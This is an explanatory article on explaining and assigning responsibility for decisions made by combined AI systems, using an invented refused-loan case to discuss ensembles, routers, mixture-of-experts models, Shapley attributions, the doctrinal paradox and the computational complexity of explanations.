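# Explaining and assigning responsibility for decisions produced by combined AI systems

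## What is a combined AI system, and what can be asked of its decisions?

A combined AI system is an AI system whose output depends on two or more models, or on separately selected parts of one model. Engineers often call this a "compound AI system." The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) applies that term to any system that performs a task with several interacting components, including multi-agent systems and language-model pipelines. Components can also be ordinary algorithms, which dispatch requests and merge results, or tools such as databases and search indices (*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, 2026). Control logic determines which component handles an input, what context that component receives, and what happens to the partial results.

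If a single model makes the decision, a person who wants to know why an application failed, or whom to complain to, has only that model to examine and usually one company behind it. In a combined system, the decision may depend on a part the person has never heard of, or on the rule that joins the parts, which is not in any of the models.

### Four ways of combining models

In an **ensemble**, several models answer the same question and a fixed rule merges their answers. Write f₁ to fₙ for the models and x for the input. When the answers are numbers, the usual rule is the average:

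$$F(x) = \frac{f_1(x) + f_2(x) + \dots + f_n(x)}{n}$$

When the answers are labels, such as "approve" and "refuse", F(x) is the label that most of the models chose. Combining models can help because their errors can cancel. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the gain is larger when the models make different errors, and it can fade once the ensemble grows past a certain size. Microsoft Copilot's Researcher agent is close to an ensemble, since it can use GPT models from OpenAI and Claude models from Anthropic to write several reports on the same query.

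Some methods for combining language models merge the answers after every model has finished. Others, as *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) describes, merge token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and feed the merged text back into every model before the next step. With token-by-token merging, no model produces a complete answer of its own to compare with the final text.

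A **router** picks one model, and only that model answers:

$$F(x) = f_{r(x)}(x)$$

Here r(x) is the number of the model that the router chooses for input x. *RouterEval* (2025) explains that an ensemble runs all its candidates and then merges their outputs, while a router assigns the task before any candidate has run. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) describes software that chooses among several Anthropic and OpenAI models based on the complexity of the programmer's request and which models are available. The programmer can see the model's name by hovering over the reply. A cascade falls between a router and an ensemble. It tries a small model first and moves on to a larger one only if the first answer misses a quality threshold.

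A **mixture-of-experts model** is one neural network with the choosing inside it. A router within the network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, the experts, and the layer adds up their outputs. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formula:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is its weight. Most of the weights are zero. In a layer with 64 experts and "top-2" routing, only two experts contribute. Someone using a chatbot built on such a model sees a single product and has no sign that different experts processed different words of their question.

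In an **agent pipeline**, several AI agents pass instructions and results to each other, so that each output becomes the next input:

$$F(x) = f_n(\dots f_2(f_1(x))\dots)$$

A shop's help desk might work this way: one agent reads the customer's email, a second looks up the order, a third writes the reply. If the first agent misreads the order number, the third may write a courteous and well-formed letter about somebody else's parcel. (Real pipelines also branch and loop, which the formula leaves out.)

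Products nest these patterns inside one another. *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Bandara, Hewa and colleagues, 2025) describes a podcast generator in which three language models each draft a script from the same news articles, without seeing one another's drafts. Another agent then consolidates the three drafts into one, so the system is an ensemble inside a pipeline, with a model in place of the voting rule. For their experiments in *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) assembled a film recommender with nine search routes, each proposing up to 200 films. In one version, a fusion formula keeps 200 of the proposed films, and a ranking model then selects ten to display. A route that never proposed a given film can still keep it off the screen, because the route's proposals count in favor of competing films.

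Nesting is also the reason to distinguish a model from the system around it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5 as a system made up of a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chose between them in real time. "GPT-5 got this wrong" was therefore ambiguous, since the fault could lie in either model or in the router's choice. OpenAI can also change how the system chooses between models without retraining them. On the Plus and Pro plans, for example, ChatGPT's Instant setting no longer switches to longer thinking for complex requests, though it can still switch for safety reasons. The European Union's AI Act has rules for both AI systems and general-purpose AI models.

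### A refused loan

This invented case combines all four patterns in one decision. An applicant asks a lender for 12,000 euros and uploads payslips. A router chooses which of two models reads them. That model passes a monthly income to three scoring models, which each estimate the risk that the applicant will default. A scoring model votes to refuse if its estimate is above 0.20, and the majority decides. A pipeline of three agents then gathers the file, drafts the decision letter and checks the wording.

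| Part | Kind of combination | Supplier | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document router | Router | An AI vendor | Picked the cheaper of two readers |
| Document reader | Mixture-of-experts model | The same AI vendor | Read an income of 2,400 euros a month; the payslips show 2,900 |
| Scoring models A, B and C | Ensemble, majority vote | A credit-data firm | Estimated risks of 0.24, 0.22 and 0.11: two votes to refuse, one to approve |
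| Letter agents | Agent pipeline | The lender's own staff | Wrote a refusal that gives low income as the reason |

The three scores average 0.19, so the lender would have approved the loan if it had averaged them and applied the same limit. The refusal therefore depends on a misread payslip, two of the three scores, and someone's decision to count votes instead of averaging the scores.

EU law calls the party that develops or markets an AI system a provider, and the party that uses it under its own authority a deployer. Here the lender is a deployer, and the vendor and the credit-data firm are providers.

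### Explanation, audit, accountability and liability

The applicant will first want an explanation of why the lender refused. Bandara and colleagues describe explainability as the ability to understand and inspect why an agent produced a given output. The letter gives low income as the reason, but the agents that wrote it took no part in the vote and could have written an equally fluent letter about debts. The stated reason is therefore evidence about the decision only if something connects it to the vote.

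*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation against set standards, and auditability as a system's capacity to undergo one. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability. They argue that a system can be auditable whether or not it is transparent or explainable in itself, as long as the necessary documents, logs and access are available. One of their examples is the audit by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a program in the US justice system that predicts reoffending. The audit found systemic bias against defendants of colour, and such a finding does not require knowing why the program gave any one defendant a particular score. Verma and colleagues also note that the public gives little credence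 to audits a company conducts on itself, and that the results are rarely shared outside the company.

Accountability concerns who must answer for the decision, and to whom. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, treat it as a relation between an agent and a forum: the agent must justify its conduct, and the forum supervises, asks questions and passes judgement. Both can be organisations. For the loan, the agent might be the lender and the forum a financial regulator or an ombudsman. In their view, if the forum has no power to question the agent, accountability is reduced to private conscience. Even an excellent explanation creates no accountability unless someone has the authority to demand or reject it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, also distinguishes accountability from transparency, explainability and responsibility.

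Liability concerns who must pay or bear some other legal sanction. A party that did nothing blameworthy can still be liable for harm, for instance under strict liability, which requires no finding of fault. Liability also need not fall on the thing that acted. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that an organisation can be liable while the threat of a penalty does nothing to deter the model when it acts.

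The lender could do well on some of these and badly on others. If it has logged every score and model version but nobody can say why model A produced 0.24, an auditor can use the logs, but the applicant still has no explanation. If the scoring models are simple points tables that anyone can read, the method is easy to explain in general, but no one can establish how it was applied to this applicant if the lender deletes its records every night. In either case, a court might order the lender to pay.

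Papers do not use the term "responsibility" consistently. Bandara and colleagues use it to cover both accountability and auditability, and assign it to the agent that consolidates the drafts. They describe a control mechanism, which can block a bad output but cannot answer to a regulator.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, distinguishes them using the example of a party guest who knocks over and breaks an expensive vase. The guest is causally responsible because the movement of their body explains the breakage, and weather can be responsible in this sense too. If the guest did it on purpose, they can also be legally responsible, in that a court may order compensation, and morally responsible, in that the host may fairly resent the act. Tognazzini adds role responsibility, the duties that come with a position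 such as parent or president.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies these senses of responsibility to AI. It argues that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot have moral or legal duties or bear moral or legal responsibility, because it is not a legal person anywhere and cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Individual people and institutions can be responsible in all the senses. On this view, which the paper reports as the consensus, naming the document reader or model A as the cause completes only the causal part of an inquiry.

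Even the causal part needs care when models vote. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the loan case, A and B are both causes, because a different vote from either would have produced an approval. If C had also voted to refuse, changing any one vote would still have left a refusal, so a test based only on whether the outcome would have changed would count none of the three models as a cause. Under the NESS test, all three are causes, because any two refusals suffice and each model is a necessary member of some such pair.

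Porter and colleagues call causal responsibility a necessary condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of safety-critical systems, accepts this for moral responsibility but notes that someone can be vicariously responsible in law without having contributed causally, as when an employer is liable for an employee's negligence. This exception matters whenever one company runs a system made of other companies' parts.

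### Tools for looking inside a decision

A **counterfactual explanation** names a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with an income of 2,900 euros, you would have got the loan." For recommenders, Li and colleagues review methods that delete items from a user's history or alter a product's features until the recommendation changes. In a combined system, an investigator can also keep the input the same and change a component, for example by overriding the router's choice and sending the payslips to the other reader.

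A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer. For example, they might train one to detect whether the document reader internally represents a payslip as illegible, whatever figure it outputs. Probing requires access to the activations, which a lender that rents its model may not have.

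A **trace** is a record of which components acted in a run, on what inputs, and with what outputs. With a good trace, an investigator can replay the case by running it again from a saved point, with or without a change. Solozobov (2026) warns in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that many logs are enough to replay a decision but not to judge it. In one of the paper's examples, a fraud check gives a payment a score of 0.72, just under the review threshold of 0.75, and lets it through. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, a replay will return 0.72 again, but it cannot show whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for that kind of payment.

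**Feature attribution** gives each input feature a score for how much it moved the output. The scores depend heavily on the method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Most such scores are not causal. They describe the model relative to some reference input, and can be used to infer what would happen in the world only under further assumptions.

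Many attribution methods rest on the **Shapley value**, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the joint winnings of a group of players. Let N be the set of d players and v(S) what a subset S achieves alone, with v(∅) = 0. The share of player i is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is what player i adds by joining S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the players arrive in random order, so the Shapley value is a player's average contribution over all orders of joining. It is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets zero, and the shares for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the shares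 for each game. Computing it exactly requires evaluating v on all 2^d subsets, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 players.

With two players the sum has two terms:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

Suppose a toy scoring model outputs 1 if an applicant has both a steady job (player 1) and low debts (player 2), and 0 otherwise. If we compare a successful applicant with someone who has neither, each feature alone adds nothing and the two together add 1. The job's share is therefore φ₁ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½, and the share for low debts, φ₂, is also ½. This adapts the running example of Sarpong and Commey, who then change the reference point. If we instead compare the same applicant with someone who has a steady job and high debts, the job's share falls to 0 and low debts get the whole 1, although the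 model, the applicant and the score are the same.

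## Can a decision reached by averaging or voting be explained?

When an ensemble averages its scores, the Shapley attributions of its models average too. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, analyse three common versions of the method. All three define v(S) as the model's output, or its expected output, when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the other features take reference values. Averaging the models therefore averages v(S) for every S, and since φᵢ is a weighted sum of such terms, it averages as well:

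$$\phi_i(F) = \frac{\phi_i(f_1) + \phi_i(f_2) + \dots + \phi_i(f_n)}{n}$$

The three scoring models from the refused loan put the risk of default at 0.24, 0.22 and 0.11. Suppose two features account for the whole difference between this applicant and a typical one.

| | Risk of a typical applicant | Due to income | Due to repayment record | This applicant's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.04 | 0.24 |
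| Model B | 0.12 | +0.04 | +0.06 | 0.22 |
| Model C | 0.08 | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.10 | +0.05 | +0.04 | 0.19 |

Each row adds up, and the bottom row is the mean of the three above it. An investigator can run the models one at a time, even if they come from different companies, as long as each run uses the same features and reference applicant.

Averaged attributions can hide disagreement between models. If model A adds 0.06 to the risk because the applicant moved house recently, model B subtracts 0.06 for the same fact and model C does not use it, the ensemble's attribution for moving house is zero. That is correct for the average score, but an auditor who wants to know whether any model used the applicant's address would have to look at each model's attributions separately.

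### What a vote changes

Averaging the Shapley values of individual models may not give the Shapley values of their majority vote, because the vote applies a cutoff to the count. Suppose two of three models use only income, the third uses only the repayment record, and a successful applicant is good on both. Compared with an applicant who is bad on both, each model's decision is attributed entirely to the feature it uses, so the averaged attributions are ⅔ for income and ⅓ for the record. But the two income models always outvote the third, so the record can never change the result, and the Shapley values of the vote are 1 for income and 0 for the record.

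Shapley values are also harder to compute when an ensemble of decision trees votes than when it averages. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests that ends in a label or a number. Marzouk and colleagues prove that if the ensemble averages the trees' numbers, two of the three versions of the Shapley value can be computed in polynomial time, meaning the run time grows no faster than some fixed power of the ensemble's size. If the trees vote on a label, computing the values is intractable.

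The combining rule can also change the decision, as the refused loan showed. If three models score an applicant's creditworthiness at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and the lender approves anyone at 0.5 or above, averaging gives about 0.57 and the loan is approved, but a majority vote refuses it. The results differ because a vote counts 0.9 the same as 0.51, while an average lets one very confident model outweigh two that score just below the threshold. A list of important features omits the combining rule, even though the choice of rule determines the outcome for these scores.

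Systems that use the same named method may combine their outputs by different rules. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, point out that the trees vote in Leo Breiman's original 2001 design, while the popular software library scikit-learn combines their probability estimates. Izza and Marques-Silva had to override the library's code to study the voting version.

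### A refusal without a shared reason

In a variant of the loan case, each model checks two conditions and approves only if both hold. Models A and B require an income of at least 2,000 euros a month, and model C requires at least 2,500. Models A and C allow one late payment, and model B allows none. The applicant has one late payment and, according to the document reader, an income of 2,400 euros a month.

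| | Income sound? | Repayment record sound? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | Yes | No | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority refuses, yet a majority passes the applicant on each condition. If the letter gives low income as the reason, two of the three models contradict it, and the same goes for a letter that blames the late payment. The only ground that B and C share is that at least one of the two conditions fails, which doesn't tell the applicant which one. (Whether the law would accept that as a reason is a separate matter.)

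The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this pattern in 1986, in work on courts with several judges. In their best-known example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and a third finds both. The defendant wins if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on each issue and derive liability from the results. Kornhauser named this the doctrinal paradox in 1992, according to *The doctrinal paradox* (2018). He and Sager admitted they had "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed" in such cases (quoted in Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012).

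People can vote unanimously without sharing a reason. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two. All three therefore vote against the sacrifice, even though a majority accepts each point.

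How often the paradox occurs depends on how the voters differ. If three models passed or failed an applicant on two conditions by tossing coins, 6 of the 64 possible patterns would show the paradox, or about 9 percent. Adding models does not necessarily make it rarer. Suppose each of many models passes the applicant's income with probability 0.6 and, independently, the applicant's record with probability 0.6. Only 36 percent of them will pass both, so the paradox is almost certain. With probabilities of 0.8, 64 percent pass both and the paradox almost never occurs. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, prove a much more general result: as voters are added, the likelihood of the paradox approaches zero in some cases and stays above a fixed level in others. They also note that a lack of datasets has limited empirical work, so the frequency in real committees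 is uncertain.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit show that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider any rule that turns the judgments of two or more individuals into judgments of the group. The questions include two separate propositions, such as "the income is sound" and "the record is sound", together with "both are sound" and its negation. The group's judgments should be complete (for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). The theorem is that no rule can guarantee this while meeting three conditions:

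- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of individual judgments, provided that each individual's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which individual holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the individual judgments about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

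The loan case proves this for three voters. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many voters support it. "The income is sound", "the record is sound" and "not both are sound" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "both are sound", which implies that the income is sound, a proposition it has rejected. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes the theorem as the first in a long list of similar ones.

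Most ensembles avoid the contradiction because their models vote only on the final label. This leaves no combined judgment on income or on the record, which becomes a problem when someone asks for the reasons behind the decision.

A lender that wants reasons with majority support could give up systematicity. Each model would report on income and on the record separately, the majority would settle each condition, and the decision would follow from the two results. In this example, the lender would approve the application. For any refusal, there would be at least one condition that most of the models found the applicant had failed. This method requires models that report on each condition, and a model that outputs only "0.24" does not. Someone also has to choose which questions the models vote on, and List and Pettit observe that people often disagree about which propositions are the premises.

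Dropping anonymity is simpler, since one model can decide whenever the votes conflict. Its reasons will be consistent, but the other models then contribute little in the cases where a second opinion might matter. Universal domain is harder to give up deliberately. List and Pettit report that majority voting gives consistent results with an odd number of voters if they can be arranged in a single line so that, on every question, all who say yes stand to one side of all who say no. The group then always shares the view of the middle voter. Models that are stricter or more lenient across the board would line up this way, but models that make different errors, from which an ensemble gains most, are less likely to.

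The ensemble could also give up completeness and leave some questions open. The accepted judgments are sure to be consistent if each one needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the models, where k is the number of propositions (counting a proposition and its negation as one). The loan case has three questions, so each judgment would need more than two thirds of the models, which means all three. The models don't all agree on income, the record or the loan, so the lender would get no answer to any of these questions and a person would have to decide.

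### How much computation an explanation takes

Other kinds of explanation treat the whole ensemble as one function from inputs to outputs, regardless of how many models agree on a reason. Such an explanation always exists, but finding it may take too long. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed calling one class of models more interpretable than another if computing explanations for it belongs to an easier class of problems. They don't claim that this is the right notion of interpretability for people.

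Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, apply the idea to ensembles that decide by a majority or a weighted vote. Write f for the ensemble, x for the applicant's file and S for a set of features. S is a **sufficient reason** if fixing those features settles the outcome, whatever values z the remaining features take:

$$f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } z$$

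S is a **contrastive explanation** if changing those features, and nothing else, can alter the outcome:

$$f(x_{\bar S};\, z_S) \neq f(x) \quad \text{for some } z$$

In the loan case, an income of 2,400 euros and one late payment are together a sufficient reason for refusal, but neither is sufficient alone. Each is a contrastive explanation by itself, since an income of 2,500 euros would change model C's vote and a clean record would change model B's. The applicant can use either explanation, even though no majority of the models refused for the same reason. The applicant might also notice that the payslips show an income of 2,900 euros, not 2,400.

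Bassan and colleagues' results depend heavily on what the ensemble consists of. In the table, "fast" means polynomial time, and "hard" means that no polynomial-time method exists unless widely believed conjectures such as P ≠ NP are false. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold.

| Task | One tree | A few trees | Many tiny trees | One linear model | Two linear models |
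|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | Hard | Fast | Hard |
| Find the smallest contrastive explanation | Fast | Fast | Hard | Fast | Hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Hard | Harder still | Fast | Harder still (proved for five models) |
| Compute Shapley values, with independent features | Fast | Fast | Hard | Hard | Hard |

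A construction from Izza and Marques-Silva, which Bassan and colleagues build on, shows that the difficulty comes from the vote and remains even when the trees are tiny. It starts with a long list of n rules, such as "steady job, no debts and some savings", and an applicant should succeed if at least one rule applies. Each rule gets one small tree that votes yes only if the rule applies, and another n − 1 trees always vote yes. A majority of these 2n − 1 trees is n votes, so the ensemble approves an applicant exactly when at least one rule applies. No tree contains more than three tests, but checking whether the ensemble would approve every possible applicant means checking whether the rules cover every possible case, which is a standard hard problem in logic.

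Brute force works when there are only a few trees. Every input ends at one leaf (an endpoint of the flowchart) in each tree, so k trees with at most m leaves each have at most mᵏ combinations of leaves. A program can check them all, discard those whose tests contradict each other, and count the votes in the rest. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, which a laptop can handle, but a hundred trees with eight leaves each give about 10⁹⁰. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) gives a run time for majority votes among lists of rules that also has the number of models in the exponent. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise anyone who cares about explanations to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones.

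Linear models have no leaves to list. One alone is easy, because its features can simply be ranked by how much they contribute to the total. For two, Bassan and colleagues use the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to an exact target. Take the numbers 4, 7, 12 and 15 and the target 19. Let each feature switch one number on or off. One model approves if the total is at least 19, the other if it is at most 19, and the ensemble approves only if both do. Finding an input that it approves then means finding numbers that add up to exactly 19, such as 4 and 15. This is easy with four small numbers, but no known method is fast for long lists of numbers with many digits. (Two scorecards that hand out a few whole points per feature would not be hard in this way, because a program could keep track of every pair of totals that can occur.)

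Explaining a decision made by a vote among neural networks is in the same complexity class as explaining a decision made by one network, which is already computationally hard. This is because an ensemble of networks can be rewritten as one larger network in polynomial time.

### Solvers in practice

These hardness results all concern the worst case. A program may still run quickly on the ensembles people build in practice, and it often does on moderately sized tree ensembles.

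Izza and Marques-Silva translate a random forest into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver looks for an input that keeps a chosen set of features fixed but gets a different label. If there is none, the set is a sufficient reason, and the program removes features until it can't remove another without allowing a different label. They tested this on forests of 100 trees trained on 32 public datasets. On all but three of the datasets, an explanation took less than a second on average. The slow cases were mostly datasets with many possible labels. On one with ten labels, the average was 2.8 seconds and the longest run took 14.6 seconds.

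Newer work gives similar times for boosted trees, which add up weighted scores instead of counting votes. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) explained 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using models with 50 trees per label. Finding a sufficient reason took 1.5 seconds on average, finding a contrastive explanation took 0.8 seconds, and every run finished. When they searched for all the closest inputs that would get a different label, 428 runs hit the five-minute limit.

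The choice of solver also affects whether an explanation can be computed in time. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) compares two tools on ensembles of 100 trees with a limit of 100 seconds. For one type of explanation of boosted trees, the SAT-based tool PyXAI finished every case, while the other method finished 20.8 percent. More informative explanations take longer to compute. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) computes sufficient reasons that give ranges ("an income below 2,500 euros") instead of exact values. For forests of 100 trees, this took 7 seconds on average and 144 seconds at worst.

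These times are fast enough for a lender that has to explain a few hundred refusals a day. But the solvers handle an easier problem than the hardest one in the table. They find a set from which no feature can be dropped, though a quite different set might be smaller. The sufficient reasons that Ignatiev and colleagues found for boosted trees contained nine features on average, which is a lot to put in a letter. The contrastive explanations usually involved only one or two. Probabilistic sufficient reasons, which have to hold in only, say, 95 percent of cases, are also hard to compute for tree ensembles, according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026).

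The results also don't carry over to ensembles of language models. Ignatiev and colleagues also explained neural networks, in a third of a second on average, but the largest had 1,121 adjustable parameters, while a large language model has billions.

### Are ensembles more stable?

Ensembles arguably also make explanations better. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of its parameters. If another random start would have produced a different decision, or the same decision for different reasons, an explanation of the one model the lender happened to train partly reflects those random choices.

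Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) measured the size of this effect in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. They trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets, changing only the random start or leaving out one training example, and compared 24 networks at a time on the tabular datasets. For 57 percent of the test cases in a small dataset of German loan applicants, at least two of the 24 networks with different random starts disagreed. On the other six datasets, the figure was between about 4 and 10 percent. Two networks trained on the German data also shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. The paper also proves that two networks can give identical labels everywhere and still have arbitrarily different gradients, the slopes that many attribution methods use to compute their scores.

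Black and colleagues propose a selective ensemble, which votes but can decline to answer. It compares the two labels with the most votes and declines if the winner's lead could easily be chance, with a 5 percent limit on the error. With ten networks and two labels, at least nine must agree. With five, even a unanimous vote fails the test, because five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25 percent of the time, and the ensembles of five declined every case. With ten or more networks, Black and colleagues found no test case on which two selective ensembles gave conflicting answers. Ensembles of 20 networks with different random starts declined between 1.4 and 3.6 percent of cases on six of the datasets, and 16.5 percent on the German loans, where about one applicant in six would still need a decision by some other means.

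Stable decisions can still be wrong. The guarantee is that, with high probability, the ensemble either declines to answer or gives the label that most networks from the same training process would give. If the training data treat some group of applicants unfairly, hundreds of networks may give the same unfair answer. The guarantee also assumes that the networks are random draws from one training process, so it does not cover three scoring models built by different methods.

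Combining networks also roughly doubled the agreement between attributions on the main measures, and agreement rose with the number of networks. However, Black and colleagues got these figures by averaging the individual networks' attributions for the winning label. The averaged attributions explain the average score, but the ensemble decides by vote, and the two can differ. In the earlier example with two income models and one record model, the averaged attributions would be perfectly stable but would still give a third of the credit to a repayment record that could not have changed the result.

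## Do the experts in a mixture-of-experts model explain its answers?

An investigator can run each member of an ensemble separately and read its answer, but the experts inside a mixture-of-experts model don't produce answers. Each expert turns one list of numbers into another, and the model combines hundreds of these outputs to produce a single token. The word "expert" still suggests a simple kind of explanation, such as that the model treated a question as a legal one because expert 3 handles law and was active. If such explanations worked, they would apply to many systems. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) notes that the ten highest-ranked models with published architectures on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis were all mixture-of-experts models.

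### One layer, step by step

A language model is a stack of layers. Each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that passes up the stack, and every layer adds something to it. In an ordinary, or dense, model, all tokens go through the same large block of computation in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with its experts, and works like this:

1. The router multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix of learned numbers, W, which gives one score per expert: r = Wh.
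2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores. The others do nothing for this token.
3. It converts the scores of the chosen experts into weights that add up to 1.
4. The chosen experts each process h. The layer multiplies their outputs by the weights and adds the total to the hidden state.

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, give the usual formula for the weights:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top-}k} e^{r_j}}$$

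(Designs vary. In some models the weights add up to less than 1, and some have shared experts that process every token.)

Here is a layer with four experts, of which the router chooses two. Each output is a single number to keep the arithmetic short, though real outputs are lists of a thousand or more numbers.

| Expert | Score | Chosen? | Weight | Output | Weight × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
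| 1 | 2.0 | Yes | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.5 | No | 0 | Not computed | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | Yes | 0.27 | 6 | 1.61 |
| 4 | −1.0 | No | 0 | Not computed | 0 |

The layer adds 2.34 to the hidden state. Expert 1 has almost three times the weight of expert 3 but contributes less than half as much, because its output is small. Ranking the experts by their logged routing weights would therefore put the wrong one first.

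Real models select experts very often. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that several of the studies below use, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and selects eight experts per layer for each token. That makes 384 selections per token and more than 115,000 for a 300-token answer.

Without some correction, training tends to produce a router that sends almost everything to a few experts, while the others learn little. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing loss, a penalty for uneven use. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse a simplified version:

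$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{E} \left(p_i - \frac{1}{E}\right)^2$$

E is the number of experts and pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i over a batch of training text. If four experts have average probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.05, and it is zero if all four are at 0.25.

The penalty does not depend on topic, so even if a batch contained only contracts, it would push the router to spread their tokens over all four experts rather than send them to one expert for law. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that this happens in practice with small batches, because they cover few topics. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, for a simplified model of hidden states, that the penalty makes the router ignore whatever the hidden states have in common. In a batch of contracts, this could include the information that the text comes from a contract.

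### Can anyone say what an expert does?

A label such as "expert 3 handles law" explains an answer only if it accurately describes the expert and the expert affected the answer. Most research has been about the labels.

Early evidence did not support the idea that each expert handles one subject. Mixtral's developers, quoted by Lasy and colleagues, looked for a link between topic and choice of expert and found no obvious pattern. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite of specialisation. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains and recorded how much weight each expert received in each domain. In each layer they describe, all three of their models had a "standing committee" of two to five experts that ranked near the top in almost every domain. These experts received between 30 and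 70.5 percent of the routing weight. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" went to committee members regardless of the subject, while technical terms were spread across many other experts.

If the same experts dominate in chemistry and in law, their activity is little help in identifying which of the two a question concerns. But the exam may exaggerate how much the subjects share experts. By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing at the last token of each question, and questions in the same format are likely to end alike. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that format matters a good deal. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, they identified the most important neurons for different kinds of text in six models, where a neuron is one of the numbers an expert computes on the way to its output. The sets of neurons for multiple-choice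 and free-form text on the same subject overlapped by only 35 percent on average, compared with 61 to 67 percent for two samples in the same format.

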